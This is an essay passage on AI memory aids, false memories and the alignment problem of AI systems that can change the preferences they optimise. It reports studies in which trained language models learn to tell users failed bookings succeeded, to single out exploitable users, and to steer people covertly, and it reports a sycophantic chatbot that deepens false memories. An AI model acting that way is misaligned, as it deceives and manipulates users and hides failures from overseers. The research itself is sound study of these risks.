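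Nearly all the gains came in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Five of these six patients improved in at least one category. This is the most encouraging result, because a prosthesis is meant for people with impaired memory.

If the method improves, somebody will have to decide which memories it should help. Roeder and colleagues mention a child's name, which has great personal value, and whether the stove is on, which is urgent. The 2018 device could leave this choice to the patient's attention, but a device with a pattern for each kind of content could not. Its user would find it hard to notice a bad choice, because people are seldom aware of what they have failed to remember.

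### Stimulating when the brain is about to forget

Another approach is to stimulate the brain at moments when a person is likely to forget. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation on Memory* (Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 50 epilepsy patients who had tried to memorise lists of words. In some sessions, a program stimulated the left temporal cortex when it detected brain activity that usually precedes forgetting. Recall was 12.4% better than on lists without stimulation. Stimulation at random moments made no reliable difference.

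Results varied widely around the average. Patients who normally recalled less than about 30% of the words gained 21.5%, while those with better memories gained 2.8%, which could be due to chance. Some patients did worse with stimulation.

Michael Kahana, who co-wrote the study, also co-founded Nia Therapeutics, which is developing an implant based on this principle. In March 2026 the FDA gave the implant a Breakthrough Device designation for memory loss after traumatic brain injury, which brings faster review but is not approval. The company cites a randomised study in which this kind of stimulation improved recall by 19% in epilepsy patients with such injuries. Medical Device Network reported that month that the company had tested the implant itself in three sheep and planned to apply for permission to begin a first human study. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a 2026 review, calls memory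 implants in general "still largely exploratory".

In these experiments, more recall was always better because the patients' task was to remember the list. Outside the laboratory, people forget much of what they hear because it doesn't interest them. A controller that responds only to signs of forgetting might help a person remember a stranger's phone call on the train as readily as the date of a daughter's exam. Experiments with word lists can't show whether this would happen or whether people would mind.

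### Photographs that replace the original

Much simpler technology can change memories for the worse. Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people 24 photographs for two minutes, had them play Pac-Man for two more, then showed them a second set labelled "AI-enhanced image". One group saw the same photographs again. For the others, the researchers had used AI to edit half the photographs, turn all of them into five-second videos, or do both. The edits included adding a military vehicle to a scene, removing signs of melting ice and changing a woman's expression.

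Participants then answered questions about the original photographs, such as whether the bride had been smiling, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| Second set | False memories (out of 12) | Confidence in them |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.27 | 4.54 |
| Videos of original photographs | 2.84 | 4.38 |
| Edited photographs | 3.77 | 5.03 |
| Videos of edited photographs | 4.64 | 5.41 |

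The edited photographs produced about two-thirds more false memories than the originals, and videos made from the edited photographs produced about twice as many as the originals. Only these videos raised confidence clearly above that of the group who saw the originals again. The label did not prevent the effect, but because every group saw it, the experiment can't show whether it reduced the effect slightly.

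Participants had seen two similar pictures within a few minutes, and some may have remembered both but confused which came first. That would be a milder failure than losing the original memory, but the result is the same for someone using a photograph to settle what happened at a wedding. Memories of one's own wedding are probably harder to alter than memories of a stranger's, but people look at their own albums many more times, and each viewing is another chance to alter the memory.

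### A witness and an agreeable chatbot

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. The questions came from a form, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each answer.

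One misleading question was whether there was a security camera where the robbers had "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The researchers had instructed the language model to agree with participants' answers and reinforce them. If someone said yes, the model confirmed that the camera was there, added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail.

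| Condition | False memories at once (out of 5) | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Agreeing chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

All the interviews used the same questions, so the difference between the two chatbots suggests that agreement and elaboration caused false memories beyond those caused by the questions. The agreeing chatbot's effect did not fade over the week. But people who had no interview made more errors with time, so the people it interviewed went from having more than three times as many false memories as that group to less than twice as many.

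Confidence in false memories was also about twice as high with the agreeing chatbot as with no interview (1.02 against 0.48), and was still higher a week later (1.12 against 0.68). But people in every group were much surer of their true memories, with confidence averaging about 2.2 on the same scale.

Designers who tune a memory aid to give answers that users rate highly might accidentally make it prone to confirming whatever users say, since people tend to like hearing that they are right.

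### What protects a memory

Later experiments suggest that conversation is a particularly effective way to mislead people. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. A misleading chatbot caused more false memories than a misleading summary. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* notes that the study tested only immediate recall of material that meant little to the participants.

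A chatbot may also affect how people judge an event. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people to write a witness statement about a robbery video with help from GPT. Those who used GPT without special instructions judged the intruder more harshly than those whose GPT followed a standard protocol for interviewing witnesses. With the protocol, people who felt they remembered clearly were also more likely to be right. The study was small, and because it had no group without AI, it can't show whether using GPT with the protocol was better than writing alone.

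Access to the original seems to help more than a label. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-written police report. Errors in the report impaired their memory of the incident. Actively looking for errors largely prevented this, as did watching footage from a police officer's body camera.

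People could check what a memory aid tells them if it kept its sources and made them easy to open. But an aid saves effort mainly by letting people skip the sources. Someone who asks it what a plumber quoted may check the email before paying, but someone who asks how a friendship went wrong is less likely to reread a year of messages.

This problem is most acute with aids that run all day. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe wearable systems that offer relevant information, and conversational ones that infer what a user is trying to remember. Ordinary chatbots now also store past conversations and use them to tailor answers. In a well-known thought experiment, a man named Otto uses a notebook as his memory. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) replaces the notebook with such a chatbot and argues that it could turn an accurate recollection into a false one. The experiments above lasted a week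 at most, and none followed people who relied on an aid in daily life. Such an aid would usually be right, so its user would have good reason to trust it even when it was wrong.

### Four things a memory aid could be faithful to

Suppose a teacher has a memory aid that holds ten years of his diary, messages and photographs. He is thinking of leaving teaching and asks it, "Did I ever enjoy this job?"

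If a memory aid is meant to help someone remember a decade accurately, it should show him a fair sample of good and bad days. Diary entries from a single winter could mislead him even if every one was true. A fair sample is hard to define, because he may have written mostly when he was miserable, and a faithful summary of the diary would then describe a worse decade than the one he lived.

A memory aid can select memories by how useful they are to a person's present goals. This works better when he wants to know where he left his keys than when he is deciding whether to resign. In the second case it could be harmful. If the aid infers that he wants to resign, the most useful memories would be those that make resigning easier, but he consulted it to find out whether he should want to resign. An aid should probably not use a goal to select evidence when the person is still deciding whether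 to keep that goal.

The aid could also support the teacher's life story. Leuenberger (2022) explains in *Memory Modification and Authenticity* that memories connect people to their past and show them how they became who they are. The teacher may see himself as someone who loved teaching until the paperwork became too much. Reminding him of the pupils he helped would add detail to that story and might comfort him. But if his diary shows that he was unhappy from the first term, an aid that protects the story would hide the fact most relevant to his question.

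Finally, he may not want to remember everything. A pupil died in his fourth year, and he has asked the aid never to mention it. The aid should give that request weight, even though it makes the answer less complete.

Accuracy seems the best default for a question like his. He can use an accurate record to pursue a goal or revise his story, but a record already shaped for one of those purposes is much less useful for anything else. The wish to forget is the strongest reason to depart from accuracy.

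### A request to stop being reminded

In *The normativity of memory modification*, Liao and Sandberg (2008) say that changing a memory can affect truthfulness, appropriate moral reactions, self-knowledge, agency and moral obligations. They conclude that people may decide for themselves whether to change a memory, provided that they do not harm themselves or others in certain ways and have no duty to keep it.

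If a woman's father died after a month in hospital and her phone keeps showing her photographs from the ward, she might ask it to stop bringing that month up. The phone could stop showing the photographs unprompted but still find them when she asks. It could leave the month out of every answer, delete the records, or even edit the photographs so that her father looks well.

The first of these is hard to object to under Liao and Sandberg's conditions, because she loses no information and harms nobody. Leaving the month out of every answer raises the problem of truthfulness. If she asks how she spent that spring and the aid describes only a holiday and a new job, she may get a false picture of her own life. A short notice that the answer omits something she asked not to see would mostly solve this.

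Deletion could also affect other people. If her brother is making a complaint against the hospital and she is the only other person who saw what happened, she would have a duty to keep the photographs, though not to look at them. Zawadzki (2023), in *The Ethics of Memory Modification*, warns more generally against changing memories without considering a person's social life. If she no longer remembers that her brother sat alone with their father on the last night, she may not understand why he is angry with her.

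Perhaps the photographs hurt because she had promised to be there that night and stayed away. Some guilt may then be appropriate, and forgetting could remove her reason to apologise. That is for her to consider, but it is a poor reason for the aid to refuse. The aid cannot judge from her photos how guilty she ought to feel, and daily reminders would be a crude way to make her feel guilty.

When a user asks a memory aid to remove a record, the aid should start with the narrowest version of the request, which the user can widen or reverse later. This default can work against people who want a record gone so that nobody can find it. A woman whose former partner took pictures to humiliate her should be able to delete them without having to justify her decision.

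It is more worrying if the program changes what it shows the daughter without her asking. If she swipes past the hospital photographs, and then past any in which her father looks thin, a program that learns from what she skips may show her fewer of both, until after two years her reminders only show him on a beach. She may be pleased with the result, but nobody asked whether she wanted it, and she sees fewer and fewer reminders that there was a choice to make.

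Showing her the photographs would also change her memory. *Manipulating Human Memory Through Reconsolidation*, by Elsey and Kindt, describes therapies that rely on recall, which can open a memory to change before the brain stores it again. A therapist chooses when to prompt the recall and watches what happens, but no one does this when a phone displays a deathbed photograph on the anniversary of the death.

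### Remembering what one used to want

Errors about the past matter especially here because people judge whether a system has changed them by remembering what they used to want. Someone who wrongly remembers always having held an opinion will not notice that it has changed.

People also forget which ideas came from a machine. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2026), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues had 184 people develop ideas with and without a chatbot, then asked them a week later where each idea had come from. Participants were less likely to identify the source correctly when AI had been involved. Someone who cannot remember where an idea came from will find it hard to say how much a tool has influenced them.

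A memory aid can look up what a person used to say, but it may miss a change in them if an AI tool helped write the records the aid searches. Suppose a man's messages to his sister have grown cooler since he began using a drafting tool, and he asks his memory aid whether he has always been this distant with her. The aid searches two years of messages, most of which the tool helped to write, and answers that he has. The answer matches those messages, but it reassures him about the change he had begun to notice.

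The aid could do better by marking which sentences a program had drafted and showing him some letters from before he had the tool. He could also write down what he wants from the relationship before he starts using an aid, and keep the note where no program can edit it. People with poor memories gained the most from stimulation in Zhang and colleagues' study, but they would also need these protections most, because they would find it hardest to check an aid against what they remember.

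Even a reliable note could show the man only that he used to be warmer towards his sister, not whether the drafting tool had made him colder or he had got to know her better.

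## What goes wrong when a system optimises preferences it can change

A tool that drafts a man's messages could make him colder towards his sister without anyone intending it. If the tool learns by trial and error which suggestions he is happy to send, and he would be easier to please once he was used to short, cool messages, training would favour suggestions that get him used to them. Researchers have studied this incentive in simple mathematical models, which leave out most of what matters about a person but make the source of the problem easy to see.

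### A reward function that can change

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a score from a reward function. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. The system's task is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest expected total score over some number of steps, called the horizon.

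In the standard version, the reward function stands for what a person wants and never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their dynamic-reward version has five parts:

- the possible states of the world, *s*
- the person's possible cognitive states, θ (theta), which cover preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person would rate an action
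- the actions open to the system, *a*
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each new pair of *s* and θ after an action
- one reward function for each θ, in effect that person's view of what is good while in that cognitive state

A single action can now change both the world and the person. The same event can also receive several scores, one from each view, and nothing in the model determines which score counts.

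Carroll and colleagues argue that treating θ as one more feature of the world, with a single reward function that depends on it, doesn't avoid the problem. Either the function scores each moment by the view the person holds at that moment, which is already a choice and often a bad one, or the choice of how to score is still open.

They group moods and beliefs with preferences because methods that learn from human feedback do the same. This suits embedded systems fairly well, since a patient's ratings of his stimulator reflect both what he values and how the current makes him feel.

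### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, in which case he keeps or returns to his original view. Under each view, Bob scores the two actions as follows.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original view | −100 | +10 |
| Bob's changed view | +100 | −100 |

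Suppose the system scores each step by the view Bob holds at the time. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, the first step scores −100, because he still holds his original view, and every later step scores +100. Over *H* steps the total is −100 + 100(*H* − 1). Doing nothing scores 10*H*.

| Steps | Always influence | Never influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
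| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob scores 110 points less than doing nothing at the first step and 90 points more at each step after that, so its total is higher by the third step. The system can end up with this policy without favouring conspiracy theories for their own sake, and Bob really is satisfied with the result.

The best policy would be never to influence Bob if we scored every step by his original view, but always to influence him if we scored every step by his changed view. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best according to every view the person could come to hold.

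Most people will side with the original Bob, and may feel that −100 greatly understates how bad the change is for him. He could make the penalty so large that influencing him would never raise the total score. But the changed Bob could then raise his own numbers, and neither would have any reason to stop. Adding the scores also assumes that a point on one Bob's scale is worth the same as a point on the other's, which nobody has shown.

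A second example, with the same numbers, makes it harder to side with the original view as a general rule. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she wants them, even for times when she is tired and would object. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana, though some would call that paternalistic. A formula that used only the scores and the transitions would treat the two cases alike, so it would get one of them wrong if they deserve different treatment.

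This matters for brain stimulation, where some of the Amsterdam patients saw a stronger libido as a recovery and others as an intrusion. Even a complete record of how a patient rates every setting in every mood might not show whether he is more like Bob or Diana, so somebody has to bring in information from outside the ratings.

### Why neither a long nor a short horizon is safe

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a policy of always doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person, whether intentionally or as a side effect. This definition is broad, but sensible for a user who wants to know whether the system will change them.

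Their main theorem concerns cases with two views, no chance events and a change that the person cannot undo. Suppose that after the change the system could earn a higher average score per step, judged by the new view, than it could ever earn by leaving the person alone, judged by the old one. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises the moment-by-moment total will change the person. The proof uses the same arithmetic as Bob's case, although the theorem doesn't cover Bob because he reverts when left alone. Making the change lowers the score once, while the advantage recurs at every later step, so even a tiny advantage outweighs the loss when there are enough steps, as there could be with an implant that stays in someone's head for fifteen years.

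Making the system short-sighted doesn't remove the problem, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example about clickbait. A misleading headline scores higher than ordinary news when a user clicks on it, but it leaves the user disillusioned, and later recommendations then score lower. A system that optimises one step ahead chooses the clickbait, while one with a longer horizon sticks to news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

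A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps to achieve or to produce a benefit, but it also makes the system ignore harms that appear later. A designer who lengthens the horizon to eliminate clickbait might therefore enable the system to learn how to make its users addicted. Which danger is worse depends on the product, and there is no general mathematical answer.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. A video service may choose each video by predicting how long the user will keep watching in that session. The company repeatedly retrains the predictor on data from its latest version, so the predictions come to reflect how earlier choices affected the viewer. Carroll and colleagues argue that, under idealised conditions, such a system ends up with the same policy as one that planned ahead. The same could happen with a writing tool that chose the suggestions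 most likely to keep a user subscribed for another month.

Users of ordinary apps have some influence over what they are offered. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models someone who decides deliberately whether to start using a service but stays on it by impulse. The algorithm is rewarded for long stays. If the person comes back whatever it offers, it gains little by offering what they would prefer on reflection, so their influence depends on being willing to stay away. A man who cannot speak without his prosthesis has little such influence, because he can hardly stop using it.

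### What language models learned from simulated users

A model of this kind shows what the best policy would do, but real training might never find that policy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether it would. They took small language models already trained to behave safely, had them talk to simulated users, and repeatedly trained them on whether each conversation got a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

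Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool and tended to give a thumbs down when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

The setting most like Bob's involved users who were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit the set-up is unrealistic, since they built in the good experience.

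The researchers also tested what happens when few users can be exploited. In conversations resembling therapy, only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging things like drug use. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same as before the training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Neither a company monitoring average satisfaction nor most of its customers would notice the problem.

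Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded. But it began steering users away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This is harder to detect than a lie, and it still earned good ratings because users never found out about the error.

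All the users were simulated and the models were small ones from 2024, so these results don't show how often such things happen to people. They also don't test the theorem about long horizons. Training over as many as ten steps didn't significantly increase harm compared with one or two, but it was so unstable that this is weak evidence either way. Except with the smokers, the models mostly exploited what users already wanted or could not see, without changing what they wanted. The experiment does show that ordinary training can lead a model to find the weak points in people's ratings without anybody pointing them out.

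A system that knew each user well could find more of their weak points. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for such systems but also warns of "preference laundering", in which prolonged use turns a system's own objectives into its users' preferences.

### Eight objectives for one stimulator

If the problem comes from scoring each moment by the person's view at that moment, a different objective might avoid it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. An imaginary stimulator shows how differently a system can behave under them. No device on sale works this way, and the numbers below are invented.

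A man with a movement disorder has a device that is off, on a moderate setting or on a high setting each day. He is either steady or elated. A day on the high setting leaves him elated the next day, and a day off or on the moderate setting leaves him steady. He starts out steady, and the device plans its settings for ten days.

| Score for one day | Off | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| His steady view | 0 | 6 | −4 |
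| His elated view | 0 | 2 | 10 |

In the formulas below, R(θ, *t*) is the score of the device's setting on day *t* under view θ, and Σ is the sum over all ten days. On day *t* he holds view θ(*t*), beginning with θ(start) and ending with θ(end).

| Objective | What the device maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R(θ(*t*), *t*) | High every day |
| Final | Σ R(θ(end), *t*) | High every day |
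| Initial | Σ R(θ(start), *t*) | Moderate every day |
| Natural-shift | Σ R(N(*t*), *t*), where N(*t*) is the view he would have held with the device off | Moderate every day |
| Constrained | Σ R(θ(*t*), *t*), using only policies that leave his views as they would have been with the device off | Moderate every day |
| Myopic | R(θ(*t*), *t*) for today alone | Moderate if he is steady, high if he is elated |
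| Privileged | Σ R(P, *t*), where P is a view that someone has picked beforehand | Depends on P |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | No single total: the policy must do at least as well as "off" by every view | High on up to six days, moderate on the rest |

The *real-time* objective is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the best judge of it. Recommender systems that add up clicks come close to using it. Here the high setting scores −4 on the first day and 10 on each of the other nine, for a total of 86, against 60 for the moderate setting. The device therefore chooses the high setting, even though the man didn't want to be elated.

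This objective can even favour something the person would reject both before and after their preferences change. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person originally scores being left alone at 5 points per step and being influenced at 0. Once changed, they score these at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns 50 points, while influencing them at every step but the last earns 185, because the changed person scores both options higher. A device that lifts mood would be especially prone to this problem.

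People often understand an experience better once it is over, which is a reason to judge by the *final* view. Chatbot developers do something similar when they train on people's ratings of finished answers. But the device can then determine which view it is judged by. If it leaves the man elated, he gives ten days on the high setting 100 points, but if it leaves him steady, the most he can give is 60. Even over a single day, the high setting scores higher, by 10 to 6.

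The *initial* objective appears to remove the incentive to change a person's mind, because the system will ignore any change. It works well for this man because he starts out steady. If a clinician had recorded his wishes while he was elated, the device would use the high setting every day, and if he calmed down, it would elate him again. This is preference lock-in, in which a system keeps a person tied to the preferences it first learned. Asking him again every few months might not help, because the device would have kept him elated and he would ask for the same thing. A milder example is a therapy chatbot that learned what a user wanted while he endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking. It would go on encouraging them, although he might have come to question them on his own.

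Serving a person's initial wishes can also lead them to abandon those wishes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. An assistant that scores everything by his original preferences would get him writing and keep him at it, even though he now scores every step −10. The assistant had no incentive to make him dislike poetry, but living as a poet changed his mind, and its objective doesn't count that change. The result would be the same if he scored every step −1,000, so there is no limit to how miserable serving a person's earlier wishes could make them.

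The *natural-shift* objective is meant to allow for ordinary growth. It scores each day by the view the person would have held by then without the system, so if they were going to change anyway, the system isn't judged by what they used to want. But the system gets no credit for helping a person outgrow the views they would otherwise have had. The objective doesn't protect Derek either, because without the assistant he would have kept dreaming of being a poet, and by that view the assistant should push him into becoming one.

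A *constrained* system must leave the person's views exactly as they would have been without it, and may serve them as well as it can within that limit. This rules out influence by definition, but it also rules out nearly everything else. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only permitted policy is to do nothing. The imaginary stimulator is an exception because its moderate setting has no effect on mood. If that setting elated the man on even one day in a thousand, the rule would forbid it, and the device would have to stay off, leaving him untreated.

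The *myopic* objective is the one the short-sighted system in the clickbait example follows. While the man is steady, the device chooses the moderate setting, because 6 is higher than −4. But if a dose of medication elates him one morning, the high setting scores 10 and the moderate one only 2, and from then on the device keeps him elated. The device also couldn't plan a treatment that feels worse before it feels better.

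The *privileged* objective scores everything by one chosen view, such as the one a person holds when calm and well informed. This is fine if designers choose the right view, but the formula doesn't help them choose, and philosophers have long disagreed about which of a person's selves should have authority. Pursuing any fixed view can also move a person away from it, as Derek's case shows.

Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective themselves, and it is meant to avoid that choice. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if, by every view the person could come to hold, it does at least as well over the whole period as doing nothing. From these policies, the system must pick one that is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other does better by one view without doing worse by another. The rule never requires comparing the size of a gain or loss under one view with the size of one under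 another. It also permits some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Staying stuck is the worst outcome by every view Taylor might come to hold, so the system may encourage either career.

For Bob and Diana, however, doing nothing is the only policy that passes. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious, and suggest that people should ask whether to build the system at all when no other policy passes. Kanwal and Tran, who extend the model in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), object that the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real cases.

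The rule has the opposite fault for the stimulator. Ten days on the moderate setting pass easily, but four moderate days and six high ones also pass. This mixture totals 4 × 6 − 6 × 4 = 0 by the steady view, the same as leaving the device off, and 68 by the elated view. The device could therefore meet the standard while spending most of its time on a setting that the man, when steady, rates as worse than no treatment, because the benefit of the moderate days offsets the harm of the high ones. The rule also gives no reason to prefer ten moderate days to this mixture, because each is better by one of the two views.

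None of the eight can directly express a preference about the change itself, which many patients would have. The reward functions score what the device does, not the move from one view to another. A man might be content in either mood and still object to a machine choosing his mood. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Letting people score changes in themselves would fill it, although their scores might also depend on whether the change had already happened.

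### When "off" is the wrong comparison

The natural-shift, constrained and Pareto rules all depend on an inaction baseline, which is what would happen if the system did nothing. This is easy to picture for Bob but less clear for a news feed, which has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

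With an implant, doing nothing can cause serious harm. Suppose the man is so ill that he cannot leave his bed when the device is off, and he rates each of those days −10 on both his views. Ten days off then total −100. On his steady view, ten days on the high setting still total −40, which is better than −100, so constant elation becomes unambiguously desirable. The table shows how much elation the rule would allow with different baselines.

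| Baseline | Its total by the steady view | High days allowed out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Off, with mild symptoms | 0 | Up to 6 |
| Off, confined to bed | −100 | Up to 10 |
| Moderate setting every day | 60 | None |

If a device only has to be better than having it switched off, then the worse off a patient would be without it, the more it may do to his mood and still pass. This is the wrong way round, because the patients who depend most on a device are the least able to refuse what comes with it. The Dutch patient, for example, had to choose between mania and being bedridden. He may well have been right to prefer the stimulation, but "better than off" would be a very low standard for the people adjusting his device.

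"Off" can also mean either that the patient never had the device or that someone switches it off today. These are nearly the same at the start of treatment, but after years of treatment they differ, and neither gives back the person he was before the operation. Without the device, the man's disease would have advanced for years and might have changed his outlook in ways nobody can now observe. If someone switches it off today, his symptoms return in a brain that years of stimulation may have changed permanently.

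This could make the more cautious objectives give strange results, because both assume that a person without the system is in a normal condition. Suppose that after ten years of use, switching the device off would leave him frightened and withdrawn. The natural-shift objective would then score each day by the wishes he would have in that state. The constrained objective would be worse, since it would allow only policies that left him as frightened and withdrawn as he would be with the device off.

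Speech prostheses raise a different difficulty, because their users are silent if the device does nothing. The man who uses one at home has kept a full-time job with it. Years of work and conversation must affect what a person cares about, so by Carroll and colleagues' definition the prosthesis influences him a great deal, even when it decodes every word perfectly. The definition is correct to count this as influence, but it puts the effect of being able to talk to people in the same category as the effect of a slanted suggestion. A rule that limited influence defined this way would count the device's main benefit against it.

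Kanwal and Tran try to make the comparison more flexible. *Constructive Alignment* would let a system pursue a person's well-being only within certain limits, including a limit on influence:

gap(*t*) = distance between the person's expected preferences at time *t* with the system and under the baseline

Σ gap(*t*) ≤ B, and gap(*t*) < δ at every step

Here B is a total budget and δ (delta) is a cap on each step. Designers choose the baseline to suit the setting. For an educational program, it could be a human tutor rather than no teaching. This is an improvement because it allows a large change that any decent alternative would also have produced.

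The formulas need more work, though. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast people change, but as written it limits how far they are from the baseline. The total also keeps growing after the change has stopped. If a treatment shifts someone's preferences by one unit in the first week and the shift lasts, the gap adds another unit every week and eventually exhausts any fixed budget. Permanent relief from a compulsion would therefore use up far more of the budget than a brief episode of mania. Another limit requires that the person, looking back at the end, not regret the whole course of events, and an elated patient would probably meet it just because they were elated.

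They do propose that a system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This limit would help with text suggestions and memory aids whatever the baseline. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is not enough where a person's existing course is harmful, as in addiction. Someone then has to decide which changes count as improvements.

A better baseline for many embedded systems would be the plainest version that gives the same help. For the imaginary stimulator this is the moderate setting, with which the Pareto rule allows no high days. For a speech prosthesis it would be a decoder that corrects errors but doesn't propose replies. The benefit of talking to people would then no longer count as influence, but the effect of a menu of ready-made answers still would. For a writing tool it would be a version that only finishes half-typed words.

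The plainest version would have to be tolerable, and clinicians would need to check it again as a disease progressed. The Dutch patient eventually had no tolerable version to compare with. The approach also fails when a patient seeks treatment in order to change their outlook. A stimulator for depression that left its user's wishes unchanged would not have treated the depression. If it did change them, someone would have to decide whose wishes to use in judging whether the change was good.

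## Whether earlier, present, later or idealised wishes should count

Carroll and colleagues begin their paper with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard that and order fast food. The assistant could follow her first instruction or her second. It could also soothe her worries about her health until she was content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

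Philosophers, lawyers and doctors argued about people like Alice long before AI assistants existed, mostly in cases involving dementia, mania or having children. Some of their arguments apply well to embedded systems, and others hardly apply.

### Earlier wishes

An advance directive is an instruction that people give while they can decide, for use when they no longer can. In one kind, the Ulysses contract, people ask others to overrule them later. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release.

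People with bipolar disorder can use self-binding directives to protect themselves during mania, when they may spend a great deal of money. Matthé Scholten of Ruhr-Universität Bochum explains that doctors can admit someone by force only when there is a risk of significant harm to health, and that the social and financial damage often comes earlier. In a directive, people can describe their warning signs in advance and ask to be admitted when a partner or friend notices them.

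A patient with a stimulator could similarly write that if he starts sleeping three hours a night and buying cars, his clinician should turn the current down, whatever he says at the time. The case for following this earlier wish is strong if he has been manic before and knows what it is like. He will also have to pay for the cars after the episode ends.

A patient who develops dementia has never been in that state before and will not recover from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who identifies deeply with her intellect and directs that nobody prolong her life if she develops Alzheimer's disease. She then develops it, forgets this conviction, and enjoys gardening and music. If she caught pneumonia, her doctors would have to decide whether to treat it.

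The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguished *experiential* interests, such as enjoying an afternoon, from *critical* interests in having what one cares about come true. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and it makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even when he is dead. Dworkin thought the woman likewise still has an interest in avoiding what she saw as an indignity, although she no longer understands it. He also thought her earlier self has authority over her care because only that self could act out of conviction or a sense of who she was.

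Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, argued in 1986 that a decision about treatment can affect only the patient's present and future, so there is no use in serving interests she no longer has. If dementia has changed the woman's psychology enough, she may not be the person who signed the directive, and one person would then be deciding whether another should live. Dresser adds in *Advance Care Planning* that people are bad at predicting the quality of life with dementia, and that such directives may discriminate against the later self.

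The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes an intermediate position. A patient with moderate Alzheimer's may be too confused to carry out a plan but still value being close to her family. Jaworska thinks this is enough for the patient's current interests to prevail, and that other people should help her act on them.

Few users of embedded systems have lost as much as these patients. Someone who has become more outspoken since surgery still has convictions and acts on them, and so does a writer whose opinion of the death penalty has shifted after using a slanted tool. Dworkin's argument supports following earlier wishes only when a person has lost the capacity for autonomy, so it doesn't apply to either of them and can't provide a general standard for systems that mostly change people who are still competent.

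### Present wishes

The case for present wishes is simpler. The person asking for a different setting is the one who will have to live with it, and doctors usually defer to patients who are able to decide. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to base a choice partly on what he had wanted ten years earlier.

But the device may have produced the wish, and a competence test may not reveal this. Meier and D'Sa's imaginary patient Ruth was legally competent whether her stimulator was on or off, but she wanted a different cancer operation in each state.

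Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) compares two people who ask for a priest as they are dying. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has valued facing death without religious comfort, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Brenda, also an atheist, sees Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican, goes back to it every day and finds God. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident and asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks that Brenda has really changed, while Bill still has his old values and terror is interfering with how they usually guide his actions. Pettigrew takes Bill's feeling of being pulled in two directions as a sign of this.

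Some patients resemble Bill. The man who grabbed a waitress after an adjustment to his stimulator said he both wanted and did not want to do the things he was doing. His clinicians could turn the current down without overruling his values, because he already objected to what he did.

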